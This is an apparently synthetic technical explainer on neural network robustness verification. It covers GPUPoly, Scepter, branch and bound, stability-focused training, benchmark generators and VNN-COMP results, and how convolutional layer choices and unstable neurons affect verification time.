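The first expression is GPUPoly's recursion again. Two 3×3 layers with stride 2 and padding 1 therefore have the same window as a single 7×7 layer with stride 4 and padding 3. The order of combining the layers doesn't matter, so a verifier can work out these numbers once for a whole chain.

A window can contain positions that have no effect on the output. If a 1×1 layer with stride 2 feeds a 3×3 layer, the combined window is 5×5, but the output depends on only three of the five positions in each direction. Sixteen of the 25 stored values per channel are then always zero.

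Patches also stop saving memory once the window is larger than the feature map, because a full matrix is then smaller. On a 32×32 map with stride 1, this happens after 16 steps through 3×3 layers, but after only 8 steps through 5×5 layers. When all layers have 3×3 kernels and stride 2, the map grows about as fast as the window at each step backward through the network, so the window never outgrows the map if the starting map is at least two positions wide.

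Some layer types can also require full matrices. MathWorks, whose MATLAB software can call α,β-CROWN, documents two convolution modes. The default, "patches", is efficient but may not support every architecture, while "matrix" is slower but supports more architectures. For the 3×3 design with stride 1, a full matrix has about 41 times as many entries as the patches.

Optimising the ReLU slopes takes extra memory because different neurons can have their own slopes for the same earlier ReLU. A setting in auto_LiRPA's *Bound Options* makes the neurons in a layer share slopes, which saves memory on very large models but loosens the bounds slightly.

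### Running times depend on unstable neurons

The coefficient counts assume that the verifier backsubstitutes every neuron, but GPUPoly skips many of them. It runs IBP first and skips every neuron that is already stable, since a tighter interval would not improve the neuron's ReLU bounds. During backsubstitution, it regularly recomputes the bounds and drops each neuron that turns out to be stable. The final result matches that of the original DeepPoly algorithm, which always completes the whole calculation.

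The time therefore depends heavily on how the network was trained, as these median times per image show.

| Network | Neurons | Training | ε | GPUPoly's median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST ConvSuper | 88,000 | Normal | 8/255 | 266 ms |
| MNIST IBP_large_0.2 | 176,000 | CROWN-IBP | 0.258 | 9.04 ms |
| CIFAR-10 ConvLarge | 230,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 4.54 ms |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet18 | 558,000 | Adversarial | 1/500 | 397 s |
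| CIFAR-10 ResNet18 | 558,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 16.9 ms |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet34 | 967,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 34.5 ms |

The two ResNet18 networks have the same layers and so the same dependence sets. Yet even with a much smaller ε, GPUPoly took over 20,000 times as long on the adversarially trained network as on the one trained with DiffAI, which leaves few neurons unstable.

Median times make verifying the provably trained networks look somewhat faster than it is, because early termination fails for a small number of images, which can take orders of magnitude longer.

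Larger kernels and more channels can slow this verifier in two ways. They put more coefficients into each bound, and in an untrained network they widen the intervals relative to the signals, which leaves more neurons unstable. Training can remove much of the second effect, but it doesn't reduce the number of coefficients.

Müller and colleagues also timed the original DeepPoly program on a 14-core processor. It took a median of 309 seconds on ConvLarge, about 68,000 times as long as GPUPoly, and 271 seconds on ConvSuper, about 1,000 times as long. They report a speed-up of at most 250 for normally trained networks, which does not fit these medians. The hardware alone cannot explain the larger ratio, since GPUPoly also skips most of the neurons in ConvLarge.

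To protect against rounding errors, GPUPoly replaces each coefficient with a small interval that contains every value rounding could produce. This doubles the memory and more than doubles the arithmetic. In the 5×5 design above, both bounds would then take 5.4 gigabytes in single precision. When the coefficients don't fit into the GPU's memory, GPUPoly processes the neurons in batches.

### Working out the structure in advance

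Besides doing the arithmetic, a program must choose which blocks of coefficients to multiply at each step of backsubstitution, work out how wide the resulting windows are and decide how to store them. In most tools the CPU handles this while the GPU does the arithmetic, and the GPU often has to wait. The program then repeats the same choices for the next image.

Singh and colleagues observe that these decisions usually depend only on the architecture. Their example has a row of seven inputs, followed by a three-weight convolution, a ReLU and another three-weight convolution. Bounds on the output start with windows of width 3. Going back through the ReLU changes the values but not the width, and going back through the first convolution increases the width to 5. These widths depend on the kernel sizes and layer shapes, not on the weights, the image or ε.

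The Scepter system analyzes the network's whole structure once and generates a program that contains only the numerical operations. The program remains valid when the weights, images or ε change, so it can be reused after retraining, but changing a kernel size or stride requires a new program.

DeepPoly's usual implementation decides what to substitute next by checking which coefficients are nonzero, which can't be known without the weights. Scepter instead substitutes every neuron that the network's connections could bring in. The extra neurons have coefficients of zero, so they don't change the bound. Singh and colleagues prove that the generated program computes the same bounds as the general one in exact arithmetic. A few choices still depend on computed values, such as which of a ReLU's two lines to use, which is determined by the coefficient's sign.

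The same analysis shows that a ReLU can multiply the storage for a convolution's weights by the number of positions in the map. A 3×3 convolution with 64 channels in and out has 36,864 weights, which are shared by every position. Once each neuron has its own ReLU slope, the weights differ between positions, and the verifier must store a separate set for each position. A 32×32 map has 1,024 positions, so the verifier stores 37.7 million values.

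Padding has a similar but much smaller effect, even without a ReLU. Near the border, the second of two convolutions reads padded zeros in place of hidden values, so the combined weights differ from those in the interior. With 3×3 kernels, stride 1 and padding 1, this affects only the outermost ring, or 124 of the 1,024 positions. If the second layer has no padding, all positions have the same combined weights.

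### Scepter's speed and reach

Singh and colleagues tested Scepter on 44 networks with eight kinds of analysis, limiting each run to 1,000 seconds on a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Scepter completed DeepPoly on a ResNet50 with 2.94 million neurons and on VGG-16, which has 13.6 million. None of the other DeepPoly implementations completed either network, and the largest any of them completed was a ResNet34 with about 968,000 neurons. The complete verifier α,β-CROWN ran out of memory on ResNet50 and exceeded the time limit on VGG-16.

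VGG-16 is difficult to verify because it has 3×3 kernels with stride 1 and large feature maps. Its first two convolutional layers produce 64 maps of 224×224 values each, or 3.2 million neurons per layer. Bounding the second layer in terms of the first takes 576 coefficients per neuron, or 1.85 billion coefficients and 7.4 gigabytes for one bound. Scepter can process the neurons in groups and free the memory between groups, so it does not have to hold all the coefficients at once.

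The table shows how many times faster Scepter computed DeepPoly's bounds on a GPU, as geometric means over the networks that both systems completed. Scepter builds on Neuton, a general system, and IVAN is another verifier.

| Compared with | Under 10,000 neurons | 10,000 to 100,000 | 100,000 to 1 million | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| auto_LiRPA | 8.48 | 2.87 | 1.95 | 5.69 |
| GPUPoly | 6.02 | 6.61 | 9.32 | 6.57 |
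| IVAN | 22.29 | not completed | not completed | 22.29 |
| Neuton | 32.00 | 25.79 | 30.68 | 30.65 |

The overall figures mostly reflect small networks, which make up 28 of the 44. On large networks, Scepter is only about twice as fast as auto_LiRPA. This would be expected if Scepter saves time mainly by removing the decisions between operations, because arithmetic takes up more of the time as networks grow. The pattern is clearer for IBP, which needs little arithmetic. Scepter ran it 26 times as fast as auto_LiRPA on small networks but only 1.2 times as fast on VGG-16.

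The comparison with GPUPoly is less even because GPUPoly does more work for a stronger guarantee. Its bounds account for rounding, while Scepter's proof assumes exact arithmetic. Scepter's overall advantage fell from 6.57 to 3.54 when both skipped the stable neurons, a variant Singh and colleagues call BoxPoly.

Scepter saved less memory than time. For DeepPoly, auto_LiRPA's peak memory was 1.4 times Scepter's, and Neuton's was 3.1 times. Scepter computes the same bounds as other DeepPoly implementations, so it has the same errors from unstable ReLUs. It can run DeepPoly on VGG-16, but the bounds may be too loose to prove much.

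A faster verifier can still prove more properties if it divides the input box into smaller boxes and bounds each one separately. The structure is the same for all the boxes, so Scepter can reuse its preparation. With this procedure, Scepter proved all 80 stability properties of a neural controller for a quadrotor, each within 19 seconds, while auto_LiRPA proved 12 within a limit of 25 seconds. On a second set of 36 control problems with a limit of 100 seconds, Scepter solved 33 and auto_LiRPA solved 32.

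## What do experiments show about which convolutional networks are easier to verify?

Dividing the input box into smaller boxes works for a quadrotor controller, which has few inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, and halving the range of each would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes. Complete verifiers for image classifiers therefore usually divide the problem by the states of unstable ReLUs, and most experiments on verification difficulty measure how far this search gets within a time limit. These experiments provide good evidence on unstable neurons and some on channel count, but they do not isolate the effects of kernel size, stride or padding.

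### Branch and bound

If a verifier fixes every ReLU as on or off, the network becomes a single affine function, which is easy to check. As *Learning to Split* (2025) explains, a network with N ReLUs has up to 2^N such combinations, called activation patterns, so trying them all is infeasible. Branch and bound arranges them in a tree. The verifier first computes a bound for the whole problem, usually by linear relaxation. If the bound is too loose to prove the property, the verifier picks an unstable neuron and splits the problem in two, with the neuron on in one part and off in the other. It bounds each part and splits again where necessary. The search ends when every branch has a proof or when the verifier finds a real counterexample.

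In the running example, the sum ReLU(h₁) + ReLU(h₂) never exceeds 0.4, but DeepPoly's upper bound is 0.6. Suppose we want to prove that the sum stays below 0.45. If the first neuron is off, the sum equals ReLU(h₂), which is at most 0.4, so the property holds in that branch. If the first neuron is on, the bound falls only to 0.5, so the verifier also has to split the second neuron. The sum is at most 0.4 in both resulting branches, as the earlier derivation of the joint constraint showed, so the proof needs three branches in total.

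A stable neuron never needs a split, so the size of the tree depends on the number of unstable neurons. A network with 10,000 ReLUs, 20 of them unstable, has at most about a million activation patterns, while one with 1,000 ReLUs, 40 of them unstable, can have about a trillion. The total number of neurons still matters, because it affects how long each bound takes to compute.

Layer hyperparameters affect the number of unstable neurons by setting how many neurons there are and how wide their intervals are relative to the signals. The table combines the layer's size with the shares of unstable neurons given earlier for an untrained first layer at ε = 8/255. These are calculated values for a 32×32 colour image, with enough padding that only the stride shrinks the feature map.

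| First layer | Neurons | Unstable share | Unstable neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3, stride 1, 64 filters | 65,536 | 21% | 14,000 |
| 5×5, stride 1, 64 filters | 65,536 | 34% | 22,000 |
| 3×3, stride 2, 64 filters | 16,384 | 21% | 3,400 |
| 3×3, stride 1, 128 filters | 131,072 | 21% | 28,000 |

Even the smallest of these numbers is too large for an exhaustive search. In practice, verification at this ε relies on training that leaves few neurons unstable.

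### Splits that settle other neurons

Splitting one neuron can also fix the state of another. Suppose the first hidden neuron in the example has a bias of −0.3, so it is on only when h₁ exceeds 0.3. For every image where that happens, h₂ is below zero, so the second neuron is off. A verifier that detects this doesn't need to split the second neuron in the branch where the first is on.

This works because the two patches overlap. With a stride of 3 they would share no pixels, and knowing the state of one neuron would not help determine the state of the other. Overlap can therefore shrink the search tree, even though it can also loosen interval bounds.

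In *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*, Duong, Xu and colleagues (2024) built the verifier VeriStable around this effect. During the search, VeriStable recomputes neurons' bounds under the splits made so far and checks which neurons have become stable. They tested it on 51 difficult MNIST problems with a limit of 900 seconds each. The table shows the results of each addition to NeuralSAT, the verifier they started from.

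| Verifier | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 4 |
| With stability checks | 6 |
| With parallel search | 14 |
| With both | 38 |
| With both, plus restarts of the search | 48 |

The stability checks helped little on their own but a lot with parallel search, because parallel processes can cover a larger share of a narrower tree. On the same problems, α,β-CROWN solved 40 and MN-BaB solved 20. The comparison disadvantages these two verifiers because Duong and colleagues had removed every problem that either could solve within 200 seconds.

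The problems came from 38 architectural variants of one MNIST network with three layers of 1,024 neurons. The results are totals for each verifier over all the networks, so they don't show which architectures were harder. The starting network also appears to be fully connected rather than convolutional. On three convolutional CIFAR-10 networks from the 2022 competition, VeriStable proved 149 properties and NeuralSAT proved 148, so the large gain did not appear on that set.

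### Adding unstable neurons to the same function

A direct way to test how much unstable neurons matter is to add them without changing what the network computes. ReluSplitter, a tool by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, takes a network and a property and produces an equivalent network in which some formerly stable neurons are unstable.

A simple identity shows how this is possible. If z is always between 1 and 3, a ReLU applied to it is stable and returns z. But for every z,

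z = ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) + 2,

and both of these ReLUs are unstable, since their inputs range over [−1, 1]. The function is the same, but the verifier now has two neurons to relax or split where it had none. The identity also replaces one neuron with two, so a slowdown would not be entirely due to instability.

The 2026 competition included 120 ReluSplitter tasks, some on original networks and some on rewritten ones. The originals included fully connected and convolutional networks. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 tasks, NeuralSAT solved 90%, PyRAT 78% and the weakest scoring tool 28%. These totals don't measure how much difficulty the rewriting added, because they combine both kinds of network and the time limit was three times as long for the rewritten ones. The two perfect scores do show that the best current tools can handle this much extra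 instability.

### Training for stability and for matching signs

Training can have the opposite effect and make more neurons stable. IBP training does so as a side effect. Duong and colleagues also cite a 2019 method by Xiao and others that rewards stability directly in the training loss. Other methods replace the ReLU in stable neurons with a linear function. The drawback, Duong and colleagues note, is that the proof then applies to the modified network instead of the original.

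Lin, Ivanov and colleagues, in *T4V*, aimed at the signs of the weights. Their training loss is

α · (ordinary loss) + (1 − α) · (penalty on negative weights),

where α lies between 0 and 1 and has nothing to do with the slopes in α-CROWN. Weights of the same sign within each layer meet the earlier condition for exact IBP bounds in a linear network. Tighter intervals then leave fewer ReLUs for the verifier to split.

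They trained several networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and verified them with Fast-and-Complete, the tool that introduced α-CROWN. They report that in all cases a moderate penalty made verification significantly easier while slightly reducing accuracy and robustness. Beyond a certain penalty strength, these losses became unacceptably large. This is expected because in a ReLU network without negative weights, making a pixel brighter can never lower the score of any class.

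The penalty changes the weights of a given architecture, although the paper's subtitle refers to exploring architectures. The method therefore provides no evidence on kernel size, stride, padding or channel count, but it does support the earlier account of why IBP is loose.

### Why instability does not explain everything

Two networks with the same share of unstable neurons can differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) created 225 problems that are robust by construction and ran five verifiers on them, using a 32-core processor and a limit of 600 seconds per problem. When another quantity, the effective gradient dimension, was small, the share of unstable neurons had little effect on how often the verifiers ran out of time.

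This quantity measures how many inputs the margin really depends on. For one image it is

(sum of the absolute gradient entries)² / (sum of the squared gradient entries),

and Troxell and colleagues average it over sampled images in the permitted box. It is 1 if only one input matters and n if n inputs matter equally. For the kernel (1, −2, 1) it is 4²/6 ≈ 2.7. A single 3×3 filter on a colour image can reach at most 27 and a 5×5 filter at most 75. But the margin of a whole classifier usually depends on the entire image, so a small kernel does not keep its effective dimension low.

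The study also tests verifiers on 30 problems from Oval21, a benchmark of convolutional networks, with a 360-second time limit. Marabou solved 20, NeuralSAT 18, α,β-CROWN 15, PyRAT 8 and nnenum 3. Seven consecutive problems that at most two verifiers solved had effective dimensions above 1,000, more than twice the highest value in a set of fully connected MNIST networks. Troxell and colleagues combine the results for all the Oval21 networks, so the results don't show whether more channels or more layers made a network harder to verify.

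Two of the constructions are convolutional. In the first, the absolute weights of each filter in the main blocks sum to less than 1, so every block narrows the intervals. All five verifiers proved all 50 of these problems, with average times between 2 and 232 seconds. If no other layers come before the contracting blocks, even plain IBP can prove such a network robust however many blocks it has, so depth alone doesn't make a convolutional network hard to verify.

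The second construction uses pairs of channels with the same filter but different biases, b and c, where b is larger. The correct class's score includes the average of

ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c),

where s is the filter's output before the bias. This difference can't be negative, but a verifier that bounds the two ReLUs separately may not detect that. If s ranges over [−1, 1], with b = 0.5 and c = 0, the true range of the difference is [0, 0.5], while IBP gives [−1, 1.5]. The verifiers solved between 31 and 36 of these 46 problems.

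Troxell and colleagues can make the paired problems harder by adding channel pairs or enlarging the feature map. A controlled experiment could therefore vary the channel count on problems whose correct answer is known in advance. However, the published totals combine results across different bias gaps and margins, so they do not isolate the effect of adding channels.

### Varying the architecture systematically

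In *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification*, Shriver, Xu and colleagues (2019) built R4V, a tool that produces comparable networks by changing a network's architecture and training the new version to imitate the original. They applied it to DAVE-2, which steers a car from camera images, and DroNet, which guides a drone, and searched for versions with acceptable error and verification time. They wanted a usable network, so they did not set out to measure the effect of any single hyperparameter.

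Xu, Shriver and colleagues, in *Systematic Generation of Diverse Benchmarks for DNN Verification*, used R4V in 2020 to build GDVB, a generator of verification problems. They first tested nine factors one at a time on small MNIST networks:

- the number of neurons
- the number of layers
- the type of layer
- the activation function
- the number of inputs
- the range of input values
- the size of the permitted perturbation
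- the image at its centre
- the learned weights

Every factor affected the speed or success of at least one verifier, but the effects differed between verifiers. For example, the number of inputs affected whether BaB, an early branch-and-bound tool, found an answer, but not whether Reluplex did. The comparison most relevant to convolution used two-layer networks with equal numbers of neurons, and DeepPoly's success rate differed between the network with a fully connected layer and the one with a convolutional layer. This comparison isolates the effect of layer type, but not of any convolution hyperparameter.

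The main experiment combined seven factors. It left out the activation function and the learned weights, and it counted fully connected and convolutional layers separately. Each factor had five or six levels, which gives 112,500 possible combinations before exclusions. GDVB instead selects a small set of problems in which every permitted pair of levels from two different factors occurs at least once. This took 44 problems for DAVE-2, which has 82,669 neurons, and 30 for MNISTConvBig, which has four convolutional layers and 48,074 neurons.

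Xu and colleagues trained each network five times and ran nine verifiers with a limit of four hours per problem. The table gives the average number of problems that some of the verifiers solved.

| Verifier | From MNISTConvBig (of 30) | From DAVE-2 (of 44) |
|---|---|---|
| Neurify | 22.0 | 19.2 |
| DeepPoly | 21.0 | 18.4 |
| DeepZ | 11.4 | 7.2 |
| Planet | 7.0 | 3.4 |
| Reluplex | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| BaB | 0.2 | 0.0 |

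Reluplex handled several fully connected layers but performed poorly on larger networks and on convolutional ones, where Planet did better. These are early tools, so their ranking is weak evidence about current verifiers. The more lasting result is that the easiest architecture to verify may depend on the verifier.

GDVB cannot separate the effect of channel count from that of depth. To reach a required number of neurons, it scales all the remaining layers by the same factor, which changes the number of filters in convolutional layers. For example, it halves the number of neurons in DAVE-2 by removing two fully connected layers, with 100 and 50 neurons, and scaling every other layer to 49.8%. Under the same rule, removing a convolutional layer while keeping the total fixed gives the remaining convolutional layers more filters. R4V can also change stride and padding, but GDVB does not include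 these or kernel size among its factors.

### Which convolutional networks current tools can handle

The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, shows what current tools can do, but it isn't designed to compare architectures. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 benchmarks. The 2026 competition had 13 tools. The table shows how many tasks four of the leading tools solved in 2026, counting both proofs and counterexamples.

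| Benchmark | Networks | Tasks | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | NeuralSAT | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collins RUL | Three small convolutional networks | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| MetaRoom | Four- and six-layer convolutional networks | 100 | 99 | 99 | 98 | 98 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million parameters | 18 | 18 | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| TinyImageNet | One residual network | 200 | 177 | 178 | 136 | 110 |
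| CIFAR-100 | Two residual networks | 200 | 160 | 158 | 137 | 119 |
| Certified training | Six versions of CNN-7 | 60 | 38 | 33 | 20 | 16 |

α,β-CROWN solved all the tasks on VGG-16, the largest network, but only 63% of those on the much smaller CNN-7 networks. The main reason is how the organisers and contributors chose the tasks. Some VGG-16 tasks change a single pixel, and the MetaRoom tasks involve camera movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the contributors removed tasks that basic CROWN could prove and allowed 100 seconds for each of the rest. For CNN-7, they included many tasks on which α,β-CROWN had taken over 100 seconds or reached its 1,000-second limit.

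The three Collins networks, which predict the remaining life of aircraft components, differ in both channel count and input size, and seven tools solved every task, so the results don't show the effect of channel count. The two CIFAR-100 networks differ in both channel count and depth, and the published scores combine the results for both networks.

### A wider CNN-7

The best evidence on channel count comes from the preparation of the CNN-7 benchmark. Its contributor, Konstantin Kaulen, trained standard and wider versions of the network with MTL-IBP, which mixes an adversarial loss with an IBP loss. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The last column adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy, giving the highest certified accuracy a verifier with unlimited time could reach.

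| Data and ε | Network | Accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Timeouts (%) | Upper limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 | 72.62 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 | 74.61 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 | 36.83 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 | 35.92 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 | 30.17 |
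| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 | 32.36 |

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the wider network had 5.8 points lower certified accuracy and more than twice as many timeouts. By contrast, Mao and colleagues usually found small gains when they added channels. But the wider network is not necessarily less robust. Its upper limit is two points higher than the standard network's, so the verifier may have run out of time on images for which a proof exists. On TinyImageNet, the wider network had 1.7 times as many timeouts but slightly higher certified accuracy.

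At ε = 8/255, timeouts were rare, and their rate was almost the same for both networks. That fits the earlier finding that training for a large ε produces much tighter bounds, which leave the verifier less to search.

This comparison comes closer than GDVB to isolating channel count, since both networks are versions of CNN-7 and share a training method. But the training settings may have differed. A smaller weight on the IBP loss could also explain the higher ordinary accuracy and looser bounds at ε = 2/255. A decisive test would have to use the same weight for both networks.

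The extra timeouts also make a wide network slower to evaluate. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the timeouts alone would take about 183 hours for the standard network and 398 hours for the wide one if the runs were done one after another.
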